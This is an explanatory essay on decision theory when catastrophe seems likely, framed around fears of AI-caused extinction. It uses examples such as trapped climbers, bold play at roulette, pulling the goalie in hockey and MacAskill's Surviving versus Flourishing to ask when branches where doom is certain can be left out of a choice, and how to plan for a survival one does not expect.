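# Acting on a Small Chance of Survival: Should Choices Be Judged by the Branches Where Catastrophe Is Avoided?

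## What does it mean to judge a choice by the branches where catastrophe is avoided?

One problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, is what to do when catastrophe looks likely whatever one chooses. Some people hold that one should then judge a choice by its effects in the branches where catastrophe is avoided. A branch is one way things could go or could have gone. Much of the recent writing on the idea comes from people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, but a patient with a bad prognosis or people in a besieged town could face the same problem.

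Suppose a storm has trapped six climbers in a hut on a high ridge, with fuel for one more night. They can burn the fuel as a signal fire, in case a search aircraft crosses the ridge, or use it to melt snow for drinking water and start down at midnight, in case the storm breaks long enough for them to get through. They think there is a 2% chance that an aircraft comes over, a 1% chance that the storm breaks, and a 97% chance that neither happens. (The chance of both is small enough to ignore.) So by their own estimate, they have at most a 2% chance of surviving.

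Decision theorists call the fire and the descent *acts*, the options open to the climbers. The aircraft, the break in the storm and the absence of both are *states*, ways the world might be that the choice does not affect. An act and a state together yield an *outcome*. The percentages are the climbers' *credences*, or how probable they take each state to be.

| | Aircraft passes (2%) | Storm breaks (1%) | Neither (97%) |
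|---|---|---|---|
| Signal fire | all live | all die | all die |
| Descent | all die | all live | all die |

A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is according to the chooser. To find an act's *expected utility*, we multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by the credence in that state and add up the results. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected utility of the fire is 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.97 × 0 = 0.02, and that of the descent is 0.01. The usual rule is to take the act with the higher expected utility, so the climbers should light the fire. Both totals are tiny, but that doesn't affect the ranking.

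### Three claims that sound alike

Someone in the hut might now say that only the branches where they survive matter. This could mean at least three things, some of which require believing much more than others.

It could mean that one should leave out the branches where the choice changes nothing. The "neither" column has the same entry in both rows, so it adds the same amount to both totals, and removing it doesn't change the difference between them. The fire leads by 0.01 with or without it. The climbers can therefore ignore this column, which holds 97% of their credence, provided that the two entries really are the same. If they would rather die walking than waiting, the entries differ, and they have to count the column at its full weight.

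It could also mean that one should plan as if the good outcome will happen. A climber with frostbitten fingers illustrates a modest version of this. He could bandage them now, though it would hurt. The bandage would not improve the party's chances, and he is 98% confident that he will not live to use the fingers. Bandaging them is still worthwhile if he values saving them more than fifty times as much as avoiding the pain, since 2% of that value then outweighs the pain. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a 2026 blog post, defends this sort of planning. Its writer's best guess is that an AI race will end in disaster and that they can do little about it. They still planted avocado trees, which take about a decade to bear fruit, because "even doomers should plant some trees". The post distinguishes such planning from attempts to change the odds. A hiker who packs an umbrella has prepared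 for rain, whereas one who moves the hike to another day has made rain less likely. Similarly, the bandage prepares the climber for survival, while the fire is an attempt to make survival more likely.

The bolder version assumes the good outcome will happen and asks which choice would be best given that. A climber says, "We die unless the storm breaks, so let us assume that it will," and leads the party down the ridge. This halves their chances, because the aircraft was twice as likely to come as the storm was to break. Leaving out the hopeless column preserved those relative odds, but assuming the storm would break set the aircraft's chance to zero. People who go from "the doomed branches make no difference" to "so assume that my plan works" reason the same way, usually without a table to show it.

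On the strangest reading, people should give weight to branches they know they are not in. Suppose the fire is already burning, and the climbers know that the pilot can predict very well what they will do. They also know that he flies only for people who keep the rule of the hut, which is to leave the emergency food for the next party even when no help is coming. At midnight the radio, which can only receive, reports that cloud has grounded him. The hut will not survive the winter, so no later party will find the food, and leaving it would only make the climbers hungrier on their last night. But if the cloud had lifted, they would have lived only if they were people who would leave the food on a night like this one. Does that branch, which they know is closed, give them a reason to leave the food?

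### Where the decision theories part

A numerical example shows why the answer is not obvious. Suppose the hungry night has a value of −0.001, on a scale where the climbers' survival has a value of 1. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do for each thing one might observe. Before the radio message, the policy of leaving the food on hearing bad news was worth 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.019. The policy of eating it was worth zero, because the pilot would never come for people who would eat it. After the message, eating the food is better, because it is worth zero and leaving it is worth −0.001.

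Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would cause. Nothing the climbers do with the food can now make the aircraft come, so on this view they should eat it.

Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Leaving the food looked best then, so the climbers should leave it even though they are now hungry and no rescue is coming.

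Under *functional decision theory*, an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The pilot's forecast is one such prediction, so the climbers treat their decision about the food as also determining what he foresaw.

Taken by itself, this last idea leaves open whether the climbers should weigh the aircraft at the 2% they gave it before the message or at the zero they give it now, and the verdict on the food depends on which they use. The three theories agree about the original choice between fire and descent, because nobody was predicting that choice, no news had come in, and the act with the better consequences was also the better policy. A follower of any of them can therefore leave out the hopeless column and bandage the fingers, and has to choose between the theories only when deciding about the food on the shelf.

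### Four senses of "branch"

Writers in this debate mostly talk of "worlds" or "branches" in which humanity survives, and these words can mean four different things.

In one sense, a branch is a way things might be, for all one knows. When the climbers lit the fire, the pilot had perhaps already decided whether to fly. They did not know his decision, so they considered one branch in which he was on his way and another in which he was asleep. Only one of these was actually happening. The division into branches represented the climbers' ignorance, with their credences as the weights. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* uses "worlds" in this sense, as in the thought that in some worlds the AI race does not take place.

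A branch may be contrary to fact. After the climbers learn by radio that the flight did not happen, they can still reason that if the aircraft had come over, its crew would have seen the fire. Their credence in that branch is now zero, so anyone who wants it to count must weight it by something else, such as the climbers' credence before the message.

A branch may be physically real. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own history. These histories are called *Everett branches*, after the physicist Hugh Everett. Suppose the pilot chooses which of two valleys to search by checking whether a radioactive atom has decayed within its half-life. If the many-worlds reading is right (physicists disagree about it), he searches the climbers' valley in one history and the wrong valley in another, and the climbers exist in both. Each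 history has half the *branch weight*, the share of the quantum state that belongs to a set of Everett branches, which serves as physical probability. Branch weight and credence can differ greatly. If the pilot decided yesterday on ordinary grounds, the climbers may have a 2% credence that he will come, even though he made the same decision in almost all the Everett branches that have split off since then. A person with a 2% credence in survival therefore cannot infer that there are survivors in 2% of the branches.

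A branch may also be logically impossible. Suppose the hut has a locker with a second can of fuel, and the lock opens only if a certain digit far out in the decimal expansion of pi is even. Nobody in the hut can work out the digit, so they reasonably give the locker a 50% chance of opening. But if the digit is odd, it could not have been even, and a branch in which the locker opens contradicts arithmetic. Asking what would have happened if the digit had been even involves a *counterlogical*, a supposition that contradicts a truth of logic or mathematics. (The broader philosophical term is *counterpossible*.) The example also shows that the senses overlap, since the locker might have opened for all the climbers knew, even though an odd digit made that impossible.

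Leaving out hopeless branches and planning for an unlikely survival require only branches that are possible for all one knows. People who ask whether a closed branch should still count need to say which of the other senses they mean, because the branch's weight could come from something different in each.

### Where the recent debate began

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing "death with dignity" as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded that works on making advanced AI act as people intend. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, a collection of his remarks from late 2021, shows that he had been using the phrase seriously for months, although the post's date invited readers to take it as a joke. In one remark he said that he saw no way out through hard work alone and could only prepare for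 some unknown miracle. Preparing for one, he said, probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", meaning the course of events he expected. He thought people who did that would be better placed to use a miracle if one came.

Jeffrey Ladish wrote the best-known reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He reads the post as making three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because nobody has a plausible plan for making advanced AI safe; the right aim is to raise the log odds of survival, a scale on which doubling a tiny chance counts as real progress; and the way to do so is to think of oneself as dying with dignity. He grants the first two for the sake of argument but objects to the third, because to him the phrase suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting.

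His own phrase comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, by way of a remark from Eli Rose, with whom he had been discussing the post. A player who is far behind is tempted to cut losses and collect small gains, but will almost always lose that way. It is better to work out which cards would still allow a win if the player drew them or the opponent failed to, and to play for one of those outcomes even if it is improbable. Such an outcome is called an *out*. The climbers have two outs, the aircraft and the break in the storm, and lighting the fire is a play for the likelier one.

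Ladish says he is recommending the same strategy as Yudkowsky under a better name. Both men also reject the bold assumption that a favourite scheme will work, which Yudkowsky's post attacks at some length. Ladish adds a warning about his own metaphor. Unlike a card player, who knows what is in the deck, people facing a real catastrophe usually don't know what could save them, so they may have to spend most of their time looking for outs before they can play to any. The table for the hut gives the climbers the same unrealistic advantage as the card player, since it lists every state that could matter. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* raises the same problem as uncertainty about what kinds of consequences are possible, in addition to uncertainty about which will occur.

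Many people reject the premise that humanity's odds are anything like the climbers'. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, is at the pessimistic end, with an estimate of "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Broader surveys give much lower estimates. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of May and June 2026, covered a less severe outcome than extinction, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance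 of that by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that anyone can produce a sensible number for P(doom). Forecasters earn trust when their predictions have a clear measure and deadline and someone checks the results, which nobody can do for extinction. This is a fair objection to the precision of all these figures, including Soares's, but it doesn't settle what someone should do if the evidence leads them to expect a low chance of survival, whether the danger is AI or a storm. Wrongly ignoring the doomed branches is a bigger mistake when survival is less likely. Someone who thinks survival is 90% likely would be ignoring a tenth of the probability, whereas the climbers, if they are wrong to strike out the last column, are ignoring nearly all of it.

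## When can the doomed branches be left out of the comparison?

The climbers could strike out the column in which neither the aircraft nor the break in the storm comes, because the fire and the descent end the same way there. The general rule follows from the definition of expected utility. Let p(s) be the chooser's credence in a state s, and u(A, s) the utility of the outcome that act A has in that state. The difference between two acts A and B is then

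EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ p(s) × [u(A, s) − u(B, s)],

where Σ means that we add up the terms for all the states. If A and B have equally good outcomes in some state, the bracket for that state is zero, and it stays zero when we multiply it by p(s), however large p(s) is. Call a state *doomed* if every act under comparison leads to catastrophe in it. Doomed states drop out of the sum as long as the catastrophe is exactly as bad under one act as under the other.

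The climbers therefore don't need to know how likely doom is. The fire is a better choice than the descent because the aircraft is twice as likely as the break in the storm, and this would still be true if the two chances were 20% and 10%, or 0.02% and 0.01%. So a choice of this kind can be made even if Harford is right to doubt that anyone can put a sensible number on the chance of extinction. A short post, *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, compares doom that one cannot change to sunk costs, which shouldn't affect what one does next because the money is gone under every option.

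The rule has two easily missed conditions. The first is that a state must be doomed under every available option. If one of the climbers points out that they could dig a snow cave and last another two days, the "neither" column may no longer be hopeless, so they have to put it back in the comparison.

Second, the choice must not affect how likely the state is. Suppose a climber argues that lighting the fire is wasted effort if they are going to die and unnecessary if they are going to live, so they may as well stay in their sleeping bags. The climber is wrong to treat "we die" as a state, because its probability depends on whether they light the fire. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and later the computer scientist Judea Pearl made this condition explicit, according to WordDisk's *Sure thing principle*.

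### What a small cost does

Suppose a patient has a cancer that drugs can cure only if it carries a certain mutation. No test can detect the mutation, and her doctors put the chance of it at 2%. The bold plan is a harsh course of drugs, which cures half of the patients who have the mutation. The cautious plan is a mild course, which cures a tenth of them. Without the mutation, she will die within a year on either plan. Her overall chance of a cure is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, on the bold plan and 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%, on the cautious one. If her last year would be equally good either way, she can leave out the 98% chance that she lacks the mutation and compare only the cure rates with it, a half and a tenth.

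But harsh drugs usually make people ill. Let c be the harm from side effects in the other 98%, as a share of the value of survival. The bold plan is now worth 0.01 − 0.98c and the cautious plan 0.002. They are equal when c = 0.008 / 0.98, or about 0.8%. If survival would give her forty more years, and she values all years alike, 0.8% is about four months. So if the harsh course would ruin more than about four months of her last year, she should take the mild one, even though the harsh one is five times as likely to cure her.

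In this case, the bold plan's lead where a way out exists is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The break-even loss is that lead multiplied by the odds that a way out exists.

| Chance that a way out exists | Break-even cost in the doomed branches, as a share of the value of survival |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% |

In the bottom row, a week of sickness is enough to rule out the bold plan. The more pessimistic the patient is, the more a given amount of suffering in the doomed branches matters to her decision, and the more she needs to know how likely doom is. If she considers only the 2% when working out how much suffering the bold plan's advantage there would justify, she will get 40% of the value of survival, or sixteen years' worth, which is 49 times too high.

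### The sure-thing principle and its critics

The case so far for leaving out doomed branches rests on the expected utility formula, which someone might reject. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave a reason that doesn't start from the formula. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quote his example of a businessman who wonders whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without waiting to find out. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*, and thought hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted.

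However, he considered it too loose to serve as an axiom and used it to motivate more exact ones. The relevant one here is his postulate P2, which applies to two acts that have the same results as each other outside some event E. Under P2, replacing those shared results with any other shared results must not change the preference between the acts. The climbers in the hut must therefore rank the fire and the descent the same way whether the "neither" column contains death for everyone or a warm bed for everyone.

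Baccelli and Hartmann prove that for anyone with a complete and consistent ranking of acts, P2 is equivalent to a rule much like the businessman's reasoning. The rule divides the possibilities into separate events and compares two acts on one event at a time, with their results on the other events held equal. If one act is at least as good as the other on every event, it is at least as good overall. A person who lets shared results affect the comparison must therefore sometimes prefer an act that is no better on any of the events.

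Some people do refuse, and the best-known reason comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. He described choices like these in 1953, which we can set out as lotteries with a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
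| Lottery D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But the two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in each pair pay the same. By P2, anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks the common preferences can be rational. According to the review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that how much a possible outcome adds to a gamble's value depends on the whole gamble. For a risk-averse person, a 20% chance of a million dollars may count for more than twice as much as a 10% chance.

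Squaring the probabilities is a simple way to get this effect. We start with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome and add each improvement in utility, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, then A is worth 1, and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1, or about 0.990. C is worth 0.11², or about 0.012, and D is worth 0.10² × 2, or 0.020. A beats B and D beats C, as many people feel they should.

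Savage gave the standard reply. He admitted that he had at first made the same choices as everyone else, and that he changed his mind after laying out the tickets in a table. If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, the choice makes no difference, and if it is between 1 and 11, the two choices are identical. Suppose someone picks A over B and D over C, then learns that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. She now faces the same decision in both cases, a sure million against ten chances in eleven of five million. Whichever she prefers, she will regret one of her earlier choices. Buchak's side can answer that being certain of a million was worth something in itself, and that the news changed what was certain. Decision theorists still disagree about the underlying question of whether certainty can be valuable apart from the outcomes it guarantees.

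The dispute doesn't matter for the climbers' simple choice between fire and descent, because when the only outcomes are life and death, squaring the chances of survival leaves their order unchanged. But if the patient squares probabilities, the break-even point for the harsh drugs falls from a loss of four months of her last year to about a day and a half, because a 1% chance of a cure now counts for so little against a loss she will almost certainly suffer. So a person who is risk-averse in Buchak's sense has even more reason to include the doomed branches in the comparison whenever they differ between the options.

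### Playing to outs

In games, the doomed branches are equal because the rules usually make one loss as bad as another. This is why the advice to play to one's outs works so well in card games.

In *Magic: The Gathering*, a player can win by reducing the opponent's life points to zero. Suppose the opponent has six points left and looks certain to win in two turns. The player has one creature, which can either attack now for three points or stay at home as a defender and save her some life points. Three of the 30 cards left in her deck are spells that take three points off the opponent. If she attacks, the opponent drops to three points, and she has a 10% chance of drawing one of these spells next turn and winning. If she keeps the creature at home, the same spell leaves the opponent with three points and she loses anyway. In the other 90% of cases she loses whatever she does, and a heavy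 defeat is no worse for her than a narrow one, so she should attack. She has to attack before she knows whether she will draw a spell, because the opponent will be able to block the creature next turn.

The calculation changes if she has overlooked another way to win. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the opponent's final attack is weaker than it looks, so that a player who had saved her life points would survive it and win. Holding back then wins 15% of the time, compared with 10% for attacking. By attacking, she gives up her best chance of winning, which was in the branches she had written off as lost.

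Ladish applies the idea to plans for surviving advanced AI. He expects that any workable plan will need several things to go right, and thinks it reasonable to start work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. Cancellation supports this approach, at least for choosing how to do the work. Suppose the other parts have a 5% chance of all coming together, and one way of working on the remaining part would raise its chance of success by 20 percentage points, while another would raise it by 10. The first adds one percentage point to the overall chance of survival and the second adds half a point. The first is better at any probability above zero, because neither does any good in the branches where the other parts fail. The 5% does matter for deciding whether the work is worth doing at all.

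### Bold play

Lester Dubins and Savage studied a purer case of the same problem in the 1960s. A gambler has 100 units of money and needs 200, perhaps to pay a debt, and any smaller amount is useless to her. She can only play roulette, making even-money bets on red, which wins 18 times in 38. How should she bet?

She could stake everything on one spin, which succeeds with probability 18/38, or about 47%. Or she could bet one unit at a time until she reaches 200 or goes broke. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives the formula for this second strategy, which he calls timid play. Let p be the chance of winning a bet, q the chance of losing it, and f(x) the chance of eventually reaching the target from a fortune of x. After one bet she has either one unit more or one unit less, so f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1). Solving this with f(0) = 0 and f(200) = 1 gives

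f(x) = [(q/p)^x − 1] / [(q/p)^200 − 1].

For x = 100 and q/p = 20/18, the answer is about 0.003%, or one chance in 38,000. The same formula covers bets of other sizes if we measure money in units of the bet:

| Size of each bet | Chance of turning 100 into 200 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 47% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.003% |

The timid gambler fails because the casino keeps, on average, one nineteenth of each bet. She makes about 1,900 bets before the game ends, and over that many bets the average loss adds up to more than good luck is likely to recover. The gambler who bets once faces that average loss on only one bet.

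*Bold play* means betting all one's money or the amount needed to reach the target, whichever is smaller. Someone with 150 units who needs 200 would bet 50 and, if she lost, her remaining 100. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy has a better chance of reaching the target in an unfavourable game of this kind. Chen (2012) notes that bold play is still the best strategy with even-money bets when inflation keeps raising the target.

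The result depends on the odds being against the gambler. In a fair game, her chance of reaching the target is her starting fortune divided by the target, as LibreTexts' *Gamblers Ruin* explains, so she has a 50% chance whether she bets large or small. If red won 20 times in 38 instead of 18, betting one unit at a time would reach the target 99.997% of the time, and a single large bet only 53%. A gambler in that game who bets large because she wrongly believes the odds are against her gives up a near-certain win for a 53% chance.

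*Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* reports Dubins's finding that bold play may not be optimal if the chance of winning a bet varies with the gambler's fortune, even if that chance is always below a half. A gambler whose odds would improve as she got a little further ahead might do better to build up slowly first.

The gambler must also be right that nothing short of 200 units will help. If 100 units would at least feed her family for a month, walking away from the table may well be worth more than a 47% chance of paying the debt.

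### When to pull the goalie

Ice hockey provides real numbers for a case where losing branches become doomed only gradually. A team that is behind late in a game may replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, leaving its net empty. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) asked when a team should do this.

Based on the National Hockey League's 2015–16 season, each team has an estimated 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds of normal play. When a team pulls its goalie, its own chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's rises to 4.30%, so pulling the goalie lowers its expected goal difference. But the league awards points for results, and a team gets zero points whether it loses by one goal or two. A team that is one goal behind with ten seconds left can therefore about triple its chance of tying the game without risking any points.

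Earlier in the game, pulling the goalie does risk something, because a team that falls two goals behind with ten minutes left can still recover, though less easily. To find when the gain outweighs the risk, Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps. At each step they compared pulling the goalie with keeping him, assuming that the team would make the best choice at every later step. A team one goal down should pull the goalie with 6 minutes and 10 seconds left. A team two goals down should pull him with 13 minutes left, put him back if it scores, and pull him again at 6:10 if it is still behind.

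Coaches usually waited until about a minute was left before pulling their goalie. According to the model, a team that followed the best strategy would gain 0.05 points per game over one that never pulled its goalie, or about four points over an 82-game season. That would have been enough to put two more teams into the 2015–16 playoffs.

The model simplifies the game by assuming evenly matched teams and constant scoring rates and by ignoring where the puck is. The exact time is also sensitive to the data, since an error in an earlier draft had put it at 5:40. The advice to pull the goalie earlier is less sensitive. If the extra attacker were a quarter less effective than estimated, the right time would still be about four minutes before the end, and he would have to be 60% less effective for the usual one minute to be right. Asness and Brown also found that earlier papers on the question,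 which used different models and data, all recommended pulling the goalie sooner than coaches did.

According to a Newswise release about the study, coaches wait for some reason other than a poor understanding of the game. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* describes a general tendency to avoid a risk of immediate failure even when taking it would improve the odds of success. A coach may also wait because fans and owners would blame him more for losing 4–1 with an empty net than for losing 2–1 in the ordinary way. In that case, the losing branches are unequal for him even though they are the same for his team.

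### What the doomed branches still contain

Outside games, the losing branches are almost never exactly equal, partly because people still have time to live in them. A card player who loses can still go out to dinner, but for someone who expects humanity to die out in ten years, those ten years are probably all that remains of life. If she is 98% confident of this and bases every decision on the other 2%, she may give up her health, savings and friends for a small improvement in the odds, and in 98% of the branches she will get nothing in return. Sacrifices on that scale can still be right when the stakes are as large as human extinction. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* argues that even an improbable chance of saving humanity is worth a huge amount in expectation. But that argument weighs the chance against what is given up for it, so it has to include the doomed branches.

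The doomed branches also contain other people. Suppose a besieged town of 5,000 will fall with 99% probability, and the victors will then kill everyone in it. The defenders could break a dam and flood the besiegers' camp, which would raise the town's chance of holding out from 1% to 2% but drown 200 farmers downstream. If the defenders consider only themselves, the flood doubles their chance of living and makes no difference in the branches where the town falls, since they die there either way. Those branches are equal only if the farmers are not counted. If we count everyone, the flood saves 50 lives on average (one percentage point of 5,000) and kills 200 people.

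Political scientists and economists call a similar mistake or vice *gambling for resurrection* when a person in charge makes it with other people's lives or money. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses a head of state who knows much more about a foreign war than the public does. Since the public can't tell whether the war was a sensible decision at the time, it has to judge the leader by how the war turns out. The threat of dismissal discourages leaders from starting reckless wars. But it also gives a leader who is losing a war a reason to fight on after a well-informed public would have stopped, because he would lose office if he made peace.

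Some invented figures show how far a leader's interests can differ from the country's. Suppose the country would lose 10 units of whatever it values by making peace now. Fighting on would bring a 5% chance of a victory worth 20 and a 95% chance of a defeat with a loss of 40. For the country, fighting on is worth 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 40, or −37, which is far worse than −10. The leader cares only about staying in power, and he loses office whether he makes peace or is defeated. Those outcomes are equally bad for him, so he fights on for the 5% chance of victory, which is the correct choice given his goal.

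The evidence that leaders behave this way comes mostly from research on how wars end. Prorok (2018), in *Led Astray*, argues that leaders who are responsible for taking their side into a civil war expect worse punishment if it goes badly, especially if they lead rebels, and so have an incentive to prolong it in the hope that their side's position will improve. In a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, wars were less likely to end while such leaders were in charge, as this argument predicts. But these leaders may also be the ones who believe most strongly in the cause, or who have the best reasons to think they can still win, and they might keep fighting even without the threat of punishment.

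Banks have a similar incentive. Shareholders lose their whole stake when a bank fails, whether it falls short by a little or by a lot, and deposit insurance covers much of the rest. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) question the belief, which they describe as common in the banking literature, that troubled banks take excessive risks. In a 2020 version of the work, Ben-David and colleagues point out that several things discourage such risks, including regulation, the managers' own incentives and the value of the bank's charter, which its owners lose if it fails. If a reckless failure would hurt a banker's career more than an ordinary one, the banker's losing branches differ, as the hockey coach's do, and the banker has a reason not to gamble.

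## How should one plan for a survival one does not expect?

When all the losing branches are equally bad, the choice depends on the branches in which people survive. An act can make those branches more likely, and it can make life in them better. If we count catastrophe as zero, the expected value of an act A is

EV(A) = P(survival | A) × V(survival, A).

The first factor is the chance of survival if one does A, and the second is the average value of what follows if one does A and survives. (When the losing branches are not worth zero, we add the same kind of product for them.)

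A person who thinks only about the surviving branches can easily consider how good survival would be and ignore how likely each choice makes it. Suppose a patient must choose between two operations. One has a 1% chance of saving her life and would restore her to full health, which she values at 100. The other has a 10% chance of saving her life but would leave her in some pain, and she values that life at 60. When she pictures herself alive after each operation, the first looks better. But its expected value is 0.01 × 100, or 1, while that of the second is 0.10 × 60, or 6.

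She can ignore the chance of survival when it is the same for all her options. If both operations had a 1% chance of saving her, she would only need to compare 100 with 60. Many everyday decisions are like this, since what people do with their savings or gardens rarely affects whether a catastrophe comes. *Survival-weighted planning* means judging the options in such decisions by their value in the branches where one survives, even if those branches are a minority.

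### Shares, trees and video games

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* compares this with hedging in financial markets. A farmer expects to harvest 100 bushels of wheat, which will sell for between $4 and $8 each, and her costs are $550. She makes $50 if the price is $6 and loses $150 if it is $4. Betting on a low price would cost her a little on average, because the trader on the other side wants a profit, but the bet would pay out when she most needed the money.

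The post's writer and their spouse sold their AI shares mostly for a similar reason. They thought that if they were alive to enjoy the money in 2040, OpenAI's shares would probably have become worthless for one reason or another, so in 2025 they preferred cash.

Cash can be a better choice than a share that most people expect to rise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $100 share has a 90% chance of rising to $500 in an AI boom and a 10% chance of falling to zero in a bust. Its owner has a 1% chance of surviving the boom and a 90% chance of surviving the bust. The share's expected price is $450. But if she will spend the money only in old age, the share is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × $500, or $4.50, to her, while $100 in cash is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × $100 + 0.1 × 0.9 × $100, or $9.90. Cash is worth more to her because the share rises only in the boom, which she is unlikely to survive. If she were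 equally likely to survive the boom and the bust, she should keep the share, however small her chance of survival was.

Nobody can hedge against extinction by betting on it, because the winner could not collect. A comment under the post cites Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky had to lock up money in advance, so he can't use it now, and if he wins, he won't be able to use it then either.

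The overall chance of survival matters again when people decide how much to give up for a future they may not see. Suppose planting an avocado tree takes one unit of effort, and the first tree would be worth 60 units to a gardener who lived to eat the fruit. Each further tree would be worth half as much as the one before, because a household can eat only so many avocados. A gardener who is sure to survive should plant six trees. If her chance of survival is 10%, the first three are worth 6, 3 and 1.5 units in expectation and the fourth only 0.75, so she should plant three. At 2% she should plant one. If avocado and pear trees take the same effort to plant, her choice between them doesn't depend on her chance of survival.

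The post's writer therefore also plays a lot of video games. The fun is immediate, whereas most savings and good works bring their benefits later, so they are worth less if one may not survive. One reader asked whether saving for retirement would still make sense. The reply was that it isn't crazy to say "the singularity is my retirement plan", meaning that a sudden transformation by AI will make savings pointless. MIRI offers its staff no retirement plan, and people there apparently held this attitude at first because they thought survivors wouldn't need the money, and later because they thought there would be no survivors. Both beliefs are reasons to save less, the first because savings would be worth less to survivors, and the second because one is less likely to survive to spend them.

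### MacAskill's case for improving the future

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, applies the two-factor split to the whole future of humanity. *Surviving* is the chance that humanity gets through this century without extinction, permanent disempowerment or anything else that would leave the future nearly worthless. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach. Forethought's supplement, *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), puts the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of the futures one thinks possible, ranked by value.

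MacAskill's illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the future after survival as good as it could be would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as large. Improving Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

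The 10% is a rough estimate. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill put it below 1% in an earlier book, raised it to nearly 10% when he encountered some of the essay's arguments, and settled on 5–10% after studying them. At 1%, the multiplier would be 396 instead of 36.

A larger possible gain may also be harder to achieve, and MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. Most people badly want to survive. Forethought estimates that Americans would together be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Few people care as much about, for example, whether humanity will put distant star systems to their best use. Work on Flourishing is therefore more neglected, but those doing it must also persuade people to care. Forethought guesses that the greater neglect and difficulty roughly cancel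 out, and concludes only that Surviving and Flourishing are in the same range of priority.

What should a pessimist make of this? Let S and F be the two factors. Perfecting the future adds S × (1 − F) to its expected value, and guaranteeing survival adds (1 − S) × F. If F is 10%, the comparison depends on S as follows:

| Chance of survival | Gain from a perfect future, divided by gain from certain survival |
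|---|---|
| 80% | 36 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 2% | 0.18 |

Once the chance of survival falls below 10%, making survival certain would gain more than making the future after survival perfect. At 2%, it would gain more than five times as much. But nobody can make either the chance of survival or the value of the future perfect. Because the two multiply, doubling either adds the same value, even when the chance of survival is tiny. A pessimist who could easily double the value of the future after survival, but could hardly change the chance of survival, should still work on the future.

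### What unlikely survivals are like

Improving the future after survival becomes harder when survival is unlikely. If humanity will probably survive, the surviving branches look much like a continuation of the present, and planners can use ordinary knowledge about them. If the present course almost certainly leads to extinction, survival probably means that something changed that course. Perhaps someone used AI to seize power, terrorists destroyed the data centres, or civilisation collapsed and most human knowledge was lost. Planners can learn little about any of these from existing economic and political trends.

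Supposing that one survives can even change one's moral beliefs. Someone might be 30% confident that humans are special in some deep way. If they are, she thinks it 10% likely that animals have as much moral weight as humans, and 10% likely that anyone can build a machine as intelligent as a person. If they are not, she puts these probabilities at 80% and 90%. Overall, she is therefore 59% confident that animals have equal moral weight (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8).

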